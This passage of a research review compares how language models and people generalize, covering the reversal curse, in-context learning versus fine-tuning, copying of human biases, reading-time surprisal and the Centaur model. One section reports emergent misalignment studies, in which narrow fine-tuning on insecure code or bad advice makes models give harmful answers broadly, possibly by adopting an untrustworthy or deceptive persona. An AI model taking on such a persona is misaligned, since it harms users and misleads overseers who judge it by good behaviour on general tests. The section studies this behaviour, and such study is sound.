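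Cacioli's main test can't support the paper's conclusion that the models memorized examples without forming the overhypothesis that names go with shapes. The models saw a new noun and had to choose between two shapes, with nothing to indicate which was right, so even a child who knew that names go with shapes would have to guess.

A follow-up first gave the models one sentence about a new noun. The correct shape's average rank among the possible shapes improved from 5.65 to 4.28. However, it improved almost as much (to 4.33) when the question was about a different new noun, which suggests that the sentence simply made its own words more likely. Even this result is hard to interpret, because training had never adjusted the numbers that represent the new nouns. The models' internal activity was therefore nearly identical for different new nouns, so they could hardly have linked a shape to one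 noun rather than another.

Another of Cacioli's tests gives better evidence of a shortcut. When some categories were defined by texture instead of shape, the models chose correctly 98 to 100% of the time when given the usual sentence pattern, but only 14 to 24% when given the noun alone. They had apparently learned which kind of word fits each slot in a sentence. The sentences were so repetitive that this was enough to predict most of the text.

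These models had never seen human text, so the study provides little evidence about what models gain from ordinary pretraining. The pretrained models in the experiment by Tür and colleagues did favour shape after a single example. But they were also far larger and had trained on images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human data.

### Facts that models can't reverse

Language models can generalize surprisingly little from a single fact. In 2024 Berglund and colleagues reported the "reversal curse", in which a language model trained on "A is B" fails to learn "B is A". They fine-tuned models on descriptions of fictional celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington directed" a certain film. The models couldn't then name the film's director. A person who has just learned who directed a film can usually name the director given the film, or the film given the director, although people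 also find some things, such as the alphabet, harder to recall in reverse.

Next-word prediction helps explain the failure, because the training sentence gives the model practice at producing the film after the name but not the name after the film. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) point out that even training on the entire internet wouldn't solve the problem, because so many facts are rare. They propose training on every text both forwards and backwards, while keeping names and similar phrases intact. *Enhancing LLM Knowledge Learning through Generalization* (2025) notes that simply rewording the training sentence doesn't help.

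In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information either as fine-tuning data or in its prompt, then asked the same questions. On the fictional celebrities, with 3,600 training examples, the model answered nearly all the reversed questions correctly from the prompt and almost none after fine-tuning. Whatever the question, the fine-tuned model always chose celebrity names that had followed descriptions in its training data.

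The prompt had a smaller advantage on other tests. One used nonsense comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". For another, the researchers built a larger body of knowledge about 110 categories of animals and objects, with invented words in place of the real ones. Here fine-tuning alone did better than chance on reversed facts, perhaps because related facts gave the model another way to infer the answer. For example, a model that has learned that eagles have wings has some reason to call them birds, even if it has only read that birds include eagles.

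In one test, the model learned only which larger category a new thing belonged to and had to infer everything else from that. The test remained hard even when the information was in the prompt, which helped very little. This is a basic use of categories, like learning that an unfamiliar animal is a bird and concluding that it has feathers.

Lampinen and colleagues improved fine-tuning by using the model's own in-context learning. They put the training data in a prompt, asked a model to write rewordings, reversals and further conclusions, and added these to the fine-tuning data. The additions only made explicit what the original sentences already implied. Fine-tuning on the expanded data raised accuracy on the celebrity test to about the level of in-context learning, and in many cases it did better than in-context learning on the larger body of knowledge.

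### Learning like a person from a prompt but not from training

The celebrity results fit the earlier argument that human-like biases should show up more reliably with in-context learning than with fine-tuning. Documents often use a fact in both directions, so pretraining gives a model practice at reversing facts that appear earlier in its input.

The two kinds of learning also interact. In another experiment, Sobotka and colleagues trained models on their invented hierarchy and then introduced new properties only in the prompt. The models extended these properties along the categories they had learned in training. But when a prompt repeatedly grouped the same entities differently, the models came to follow the prompt's grouping. Changing the categories by further training was harder, and models that had first learned a conflicting hierarchy learned the new one less well than models that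 hadn't.

If a model generalizes more like a person from its prompt than from training, tests that use only prompts can mislead developers about how it will respond to training. A model that applies a rule sensibly when developers describe it in a prompt may learn something narrower when they fine-tune it on examples. Training the model on conclusions it draws from prompts may reduce this gap, but it will also reinforce any mistaken ones.

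Lampinen and colleagues measured correct answers, though, and didn't compare the model with people. Reversing a fact is useful even if a model doesn't reach the answer as a person would, and GPT-4's answers about non-monotonicity show that generalization from a prompt can also differ from people's. Their main experiments used a single model from 2024, and they leave newer reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, to later work. Such a model might get around the reversal curse by recalling several directors and checking the films of each, even if its parameters still stored the fact in only one direction.

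### Narrow fine-tuning that changes wider conduct

The effects of fine-tuning can also extend far beyond its examples. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write code with security flaws, and the models began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the models gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions that the researchers had specified in advance. The lower figure is a better guide to how common the behaviour was.

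Other kinds of harmful training data have similar effects. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which Turner and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7% and lowered its score on a test of honesty from 56% to 46%. *Emergent misalignment via in-context learning*, a 2025 paper cited in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), reports that narrow examples in a prompt can also make a model broadly misaligned without fine-tuning.

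Most of the wider misalignment disappeared when Betley and colleagues changed the request to present almost identical flawed code as teaching material for a course on computer security.

This supports the idea that a model treats its training examples as evidence about who wrote them. In human text, someone who secretly puts security flaws in a stranger's program is likely to be untrustworthy in other ways, while someone who writes the same code for a class is not. According to the persona account, fine-tuning on the secretly flawed code shifts the model towards the first kind of character, so the model also takes on that character's other traits.

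*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause as still contested. Some researchers favor the persona explanation, some attribute the effect to the intent or context that the data imply, and others attribute it to the training process itself. Training changes the parameters that most easily reduce error on the examples. If some of those parameters also affect unrelated answers, misalignment could spread even if the model infers nothing about who wrote the examples.

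Several findings favour the persona explanation. *Knowingly Wrong* reports that models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad advice change in nearly the same internal direction. It also describes work by Wang and colleagues, who found a feature of a model's internal activity that they associate with a toxic character. This feature predicts emergent misalignment, and changing it changes how misaligned the model is. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that a shared structure of this kind already existed in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before the harmful fine-tuning. From the first training step, the push towards broad misalignment depended on the intent the examples implied.

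Some evidence also suggests that training produces a broadly misaligned solution more readily than a narrow one, as Soligo and colleagues argued in 2026. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different training schedules to find a model that learned the narrow task equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere, and found no strong examples. They also found that misalignment varied across questions, and that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning could help predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards.

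These explanations may be compatible. If pretraining has already given the model a representation of untrustworthy people, strengthening it could be the easiest way to fit the examples. The security course doesn't distinguish the explanations by itself. A model already gives flawed code a high probability when the prompt asks for it, so training on such examples may change the model less, regardless of how it represents the author. To separate the explanations, researchers could choose examples that the model initially gives equal probability but that imply different intentions.

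### Whether people would generalize the same way

How human-like emergent misalignment looks depends on whether one compares the model with a reader or with a person in training. A reader who sees a programmer secretly sabotage a stranger's code will probably expect the programmer to lie about other things too. But a person whose employer makes them write insecure code doesn't usually start giving strangers dangerous medical advice. If the persona explanation is right, emergent misalignment is more like how people judge someone else's character than how their own character changes.

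A direct test would show people the fine-tuning examples and ask them to predict how whoever wrote them would answer the 48 other questions. If the model takes on the character that a reader would infer from the examples, it should be most misaligned on the questions where people expect the worst answers. This comparison would be informative because Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment varied across questions, which gives a pattern to compare with people's predictions.

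Some results are harder to explain as a single, stable change of character. *Knowingly Wrong* describes experiments in which Dubiński and colleagues tried to reduce emergent misalignment, for instance by mixing in harmless data or fine-tuning on it afterwards. The models then did well on general tests but were still misaligned when a prompt resembled the original training examples. They might have learned that the untrustworthy author appears only in certain contexts, or they might have learned a habit tied to those contexts without learning a character. A deceptive character would also behave well most of the time, so good behaviour on general tests doesn't rule out the persona explanation.

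## Telling imitation of human answers from human-like processing

A bat and a ball cost 110 cents together, and the bat costs 100 cents more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. A language model that also answers 10 cents may have made the same mistake, subtracting 100 from 110. Or it may have learned that answer from the many texts that discuss this puzzle.

These explanations predict different results when researchers change the training text, the task or the measurement. If a model copies answers, its bias should follow how people are described in the training text, and it should do badly on versions of a task that nobody has written about. If it reaches answers roughly as people do, it should also match people on measures that are seldom written down, such as how long a reader spends on each word. But people also copy each other and struggle with unfamiliar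 tasks, so these tests need human participants as well as models.

### Changing what the text reports about people

Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested for imitation directly in *Mimicry Without Understanding* by telling models how people had chosen and then asking the models to choose for themselves. They ran GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct 100 times in each condition.

The first study used two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas. The model was told that they were equal in value but that people still prefer one of them, for example choosing 26 Tenits over 28 Tanas. The model then chose between a sure amount of one currency and a lottery that paid either 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas. When the sure amount was also 10, people's reported preference decided the choice in 37.5% of runs. When the sure amount was 5, so that copying people would halve the expected payoff, the figure fell to 17.0%.

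In the second study, the prompt reported that people chose 28 Tenits over 26 Tanas. People might do that even if they valued the currencies equally, so it isn't evidence of a preference for Tenits. The models favoured Tenits anyway. The effect size was 0.72 standard deviations, similar to that in the first study, which the paper gives as 0.61 in one place and 0.82 in another. GPT-4o's written answers always treated the reported choices as a sign that people liked Tenits better.

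Yechiam and Tarabeih consider this a failure of logic. But the prompt introduced the examples with the words "people tend to treat them differently", and a human reader might also take them as illustrations of a preference. In the earlier bee and orangutan example, people seemed to consider why someone had chosen to mention a particular case. Yechiam and Tarabeih's study had no human participants, so it can't show whether people would draw the same conclusion.

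The third and fourth studies concerned loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. The models decided whether to accept coin tosses that paid 6 dollars on tails and cost a varying amount on heads. Yechiam and Tarabeih used the decisions to estimate λ, the weight of a loss relative to an equal gain, where a λ of 1 means no loss aversion. If a model accepted a possible loss of 4 dollars but refused 5, λ was the average of 6/4 and 6/5, or 1.35.

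For the third study, the prompt described an invented experiment whose participants were either loss-averse or the opposite, "gain-seeking". For the fourth, it contained the abstract of one of three real reviews of loss aversion, which disagree about how strong the bias is. (Yechiam co-wrote the review that found the least.)

| Content of the prompt | λ for GPT-4o | λ for Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Invented experiment with loss-averse participants | 1.26 | 1.74 |
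| Invented experiment with gain-seeking participants | 1.07 | 0.94 |
| Abstract reporting a λ of 1.96 | 1.79 | 1.17 |
| Abstract reporting a λ of 1.07 | 1.04 | 1.05 |

Without any report about people, GPT-4o's λ was 1.09, so reading one abstract turned a very slight bias into a strong one. Reading the full paper had a smaller effect than reading the abstract, with a λ of 1.52 after the review that reported the strongest bias. The models therefore copied loss aversion even when it was described as a bias. The size of the invented experiment also made almost no difference, although 43 participants are much weaker evidence about people in general than 10,583.

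In the fourth study, the models may simply have been following their prompt, which told them to answer using only the information provided. The paper describes no such instruction for the third study, so that study is better evidence of copying.

Copying weakened in the first two studies as it became more costly, but the third didn't show this pattern. When GPT-4o answered for all the coin tosses together in a follow-up, rather than one at a time, the reported behaviour affected only its answer for the toss with an equal gain and loss.

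These results favour imitation, at least for GPT-4o's loss aversion. If the model had a stable tendency to overweight losses, a report about other people shouldn't have changed it so much. But people also follow each other's choices, a habit psychologists call social proof, so copying doesn't necessarily make a model unlike people.

The reports were also in the prompt, so the studies show that a model can pick up a bias by reading about it, but not that models got their existing biases this way in pretraining. Testing that would require training two models that differ only in whether their training text discusses the bias. Researchers did something similar when they removed drawings from CLIP's training images.

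### Altering a familiar task

Another approach keeps the reasoning a task requires but changes a familiar assumption, so that a memorized answer will be wrong. For example, 45 + 36 is 81 in ordinary numbers but 82 in base nine, where each place is worth nine times as much as the one to its right. Researchers call such variants counterfactual tasks.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (*Reasoning or Reciting?*, 2023) tested language models on ordinary and counterfactual versions of 11 tasks. GPT-4 did consistently and substantially worse on the counterfactual versions, but still had some success. Memorized answers can't explain that success, so the result fits a mixture of general skill and reliance on familiar cases. A drop in accuracy doesn't by itself show that a model is unlike people, because most people would also make more mistakes doing arithmetic in base nine than in base ten.

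Researchers have tested both people and language models on letter-string analogies. If "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", then "i j k l" should become "i j k m", because the last letter moves one step along the alphabet. Researchers can also shuffle the alphabet. If it begins "x l k w b f", and "x l k w" becomes "x l k b", then "l k w b" should become "l k w f". Lewis and Mitchell found that language models did worse with shuffled alphabets than with the normal one, and other critics found the same when the letter also had to move more than one step.

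*Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) replies that the models have trouble with counting positions in the new alphabet, not with seeing the analogy. GPT-4 solved the problems about as well as people when it could write and run code to do the counting, and did significantly worse without code.

GPT-4's success on these analogy problems when it could run code is good evidence that it wasn't just reciting analogies it had seen. It is weaker evidence of human-like processing, since people solved the same problems without running code. GPT-4 and people may find the rule in a similar way and apply it differently, but success rates alone can't establish that they find it in a similar way.

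GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these results are a poor guide to how well current models handle such changes. Newer models may also stop resembling people because they make fewer mistakes. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which early language models had human-like biases that tended to disappear in newer models with more post-training. A model that solves every version of the bat-and-ball puzzle passes the test for memorization, but it no longer makes the error that made the comparison with people interesting.

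### Which words slow readers down

People read a word faster when they can predict it. Researchers compare their reading times with a model's surprisal, which is high when the model gave the word a low probability:

$$\text{surprisal} = -\log_2 P(\text{word} \mid \text{preceding words})$$

A word with probability 1/4 has a surprisal of 2 bits, and one with probability 1/1,000 has about 10. If a model's predictions resemble a reader's, its surprisal should be highest where the reader slows down.

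For several years, language models that predicted text better also predicted reading times better. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, examined why larger transformers predict reading times worse even though they predict text better.

Memorization is a possible explanation. Suppose a news story mentions an obscure mayor. A reader who has never heard of her might give her surname a probability of 1/1,000, while a model trained on many articles about the town might give it 1/4. The model's surprisal is then only 2 bits, which predicts that people will read the name quickly, but they slow down. Larger models can memorize a greater number of rare words and names, so they should underestimate reading times more often.

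Oh (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, varied the amount of training data and the size of the model to reconcile the conflicting findings. Most models of a modern size predicted reading times best after about two billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training. With further training, they predicted text better, but their predictions matched human expectations less closely. Very small models also matched human expectations less well, so some capacity helps, but Oh attributes the poor fit of large models mainly to the enormous amount of training data.

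Two billion tokens is many times what a person needs to learn a language, but a tiny share of what current models are trained on. The peak is therefore closer to the amount of language a person experiences than to the amount used in web-scale training.

A second difference is memory. Readers slow down at the main verb of a sentence like "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit escaped", presumably because they struggle to keep track of so many unfinished phrases. Oh and Schuler describe research in which GPT-2 didn't accurately predict this slowdown. They also describe a study of English and Japanese in which models with limited access to earlier words underestimated reading times less than ordinary models did. Blurring images also made CLIP-type models more human-like. Both changes removed information that people don't have.

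Reading times are some of the better evidence for shared processing, because ordinary text contains almost no record of where its readers paused. A model can't have learned to copy those pauses, so when its surprisal predicts them, the model and the readers probably have similar expectations, though they may form them by different steps. Larger models predict human-written text better but reading times less well, and this worsening fit is equally hard to explain as imitation of human behaviour.

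### Training a model on human choices

Centaur is the largest attempt to train human behaviour into a language model. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, including 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. They fine-tuned Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B to predict the choices but not the surrounding text. This resembles training vision models on human similarity judgments, though Centaur learned from what people did over a whole experiment.

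The researchers scored models by the negative log-likelihood of people's choices, which is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the choice a person actually made. Lower scores are better. Centaur scored 0.44 for new participants, equivalent to giving each actual choice a probability of 64%. The original Llama scored 0.58, equivalent to 56%.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialized cognitive models |
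|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in the training experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Repeated choice among three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | Not tested |

The last three rows are about generalization. The new story involved magic carpets instead of the spaceships in the training data. The training data included repeated choices between two options or among more than three, but never exactly three, and it contained no logic problems. Centaur also did well on six other types of experiment, including moral decisions and economic games.

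Binz and colleagues also ran Centaur through experiments on its own, so that each choice depended on its earlier ones. In a task about exploring unfamiliar options, it averaged 54.1 points and people averaged 52.8. In another, its runs showed the same mix of learning strategies that people used, rather than all following an average strategy.

People tend to take longer when a choice is more uncertain, and Centaur's uncertainty accounted for their response times better than the uncertainty of Llama or the cognitive models. Statistical models based on each measure of uncertainty explained 87% of the variation in response times for Centaur, 75% for Llama and 77% for the cognitive models, though these figures include general differences between participants. Centaur was trained only on choices, so this match is some evidence that it learned which decisions people find hard as well as which option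 they pick.

### What Centaur relies on

In most of these tests, Centaur's input included all of a participant's earlier choices, and people's choices often follow simple patterns. If someone choosing between two options repeats their previous choice 80% of the time, a model that used only this pattern, with no information about the task, would score 0.50, better than the cognitive models' average of 0.56. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, attribute much of Centaur's advantage to such patterns. They found that Centaur outperformed specialized models even without a description of the task, but did worse than them in other tasks when the record of earlier choices was removed.

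Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this on the four tasks where Centaur had done best. They changed its input in three ways:

- They removed the instructions but kept the description of each round and its results. Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to always output the letter J. Centaur should then have stopped predicting people's real choices, but it again beat the cognitive models on all four.
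- They removed everything except the sequence of choices. Centaur beat the cognitive models on two of the four.

Centaur did better with the original text than with any of these versions, so it uses some information about the task. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial patterns and doesn't truly understand instructions.

I think the third change supports them better than the first two. A description such as "You press J and get 0 points" still reveals a lot about a task without its instructions. The order to output J came before a record of someone who had pressed other keys and was plainly not following it. Centaur was trained to predict what people do, so it was reasonable for it to predict that this person would continue as before. But this also means that Centaur can't be trusted to show how people would react to a new instruction.

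When Centaur is given only the sequence of choices, however, it has no problem to solve, so its success on two tasks can only come from patterns in those choices. The patterns are a real part of human behaviour, and using them is a legitimate way to predict it. But this makes Centaur's high scores much weaker evidence that it learns or decides as people do.

Centaur also lacks some human limits. Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, argue that basic constraints on human cognition don't apply to it, so simple changes to an experiment can produce wildly implausible behaviour. *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (*Science*, 2025) reports that in their tests Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly remember about seven, and could be prompted to respond in 1 millisecond. The digit recall is stronger evidence than the response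 time, since a language model asked for a reaction time may just be writing down a number.

According to lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh, Centaur predicted people's digit recall better than specialized models did at the list lengths in its evaluation. It matched the results of a limited memory without having one, and the difference became apparent with longer lists. This is a clear case of imitation that failed outside the range of the training data.

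Other critics object to any inference from predictions to human-like processing. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, and expects that the same method would fit almost any data with statistical regularities, whether or not they came from people. If so, a good fit shows that the method is flexible, not that the network was human-like to begin with. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that Centaur's developers assume functionalism without defending it. Functionalism is roughly the view that what makes something a mind is what it does rather than what it is made of. But even a functionalist might care about the intermediate steps, and the digit test is evidence that these differ from the steps people use.

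Binz and colleagues (2026) partly answered the charge that Centaur can't generalize by testing it on new tasks from a larger collection of experiments. It predicted people's choices an average of 0.28 standard deviations better than the same model did before training on human data, which makes it unlikely that Centaur had only memorized particular experiments. But Centaur could also have learned to repeat people's earlier choices, and the result doesn't rule this out because that shortcut could work on new tasks too. Testing Centaur on the new tasks without the record of earlier choices would be more informative.

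Centaur may help explain behaviour even if it isn't itself an explanation. In one experiment about choosing between products, Binz and colleagues examined choices that Centaur predicted well and a simple theory didn't. They used those choices to revise the theory, which then predicted people about as well as Centaur did and was still easy to understand. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) has AI agents develop theories from fifty experiments with participants simulated by Centaur, then tests the theories on ten experiments with people. It reports that the theories can generalize to humans. This doesn't require Centaur to process problems as people do, because a theory can be tested on people wherever it came from.

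### How much of the match comes from pretraining

Centaur began as a pretrained model, and pretraining alone makes models fairly good at predicting people. The 2026 study by Binz and colleagues compared pretrained models with versions that developers had trained further to follow instructions, reason step by step or process images. The experiments covered 208,021 people and about 25.9 million responses. The pretrained version predicted human responses better in almost every comparison, by an average of 0.11 standard deviations over instruction-trained versions and 0.14 over reasoning-trained versions.

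A model can score worse on this measure just by becoming too confident. If people choose an option 70% of the time, a model that gives it 70% scores 0.61, while one that gives it 95% scores a worse 0.93, even though both predict the same most likely answer. Overconfidence alone shouldn't reduce how often the model's top choice matches people's responses, but Binz and colleagues report that these matches became less frequent after post-training. Post-training therefore seems to change which answers models predict people will give.

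The gap was largest in reasoning and in experiments on language. Binz and colleagues suggest that pretrained models capture human heuristics and biases, which training for correct answers then overwrites. Further training on human choices improved Centaur's match, so post-training doesn't have to reduce it.

This makes human text a likely source of much of the resemblance, but it fits both imitation and shared processing. In the Qwen family, newer pretrained models predicted people's responses better than older ones. That result also fits both explanations, and it doesn't isolate the effect of size.

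Some of the improvement might come from papers about the experiments. GPT-4o became more loss-averse after it was given text describing people as loss-averse, and a newer model's training text may contain more reports of what participants did. Researchers could check this by testing whether a model predicts people equally well in experiments published before and after its training cutoff. If it does, reports of the results can't explain the match.
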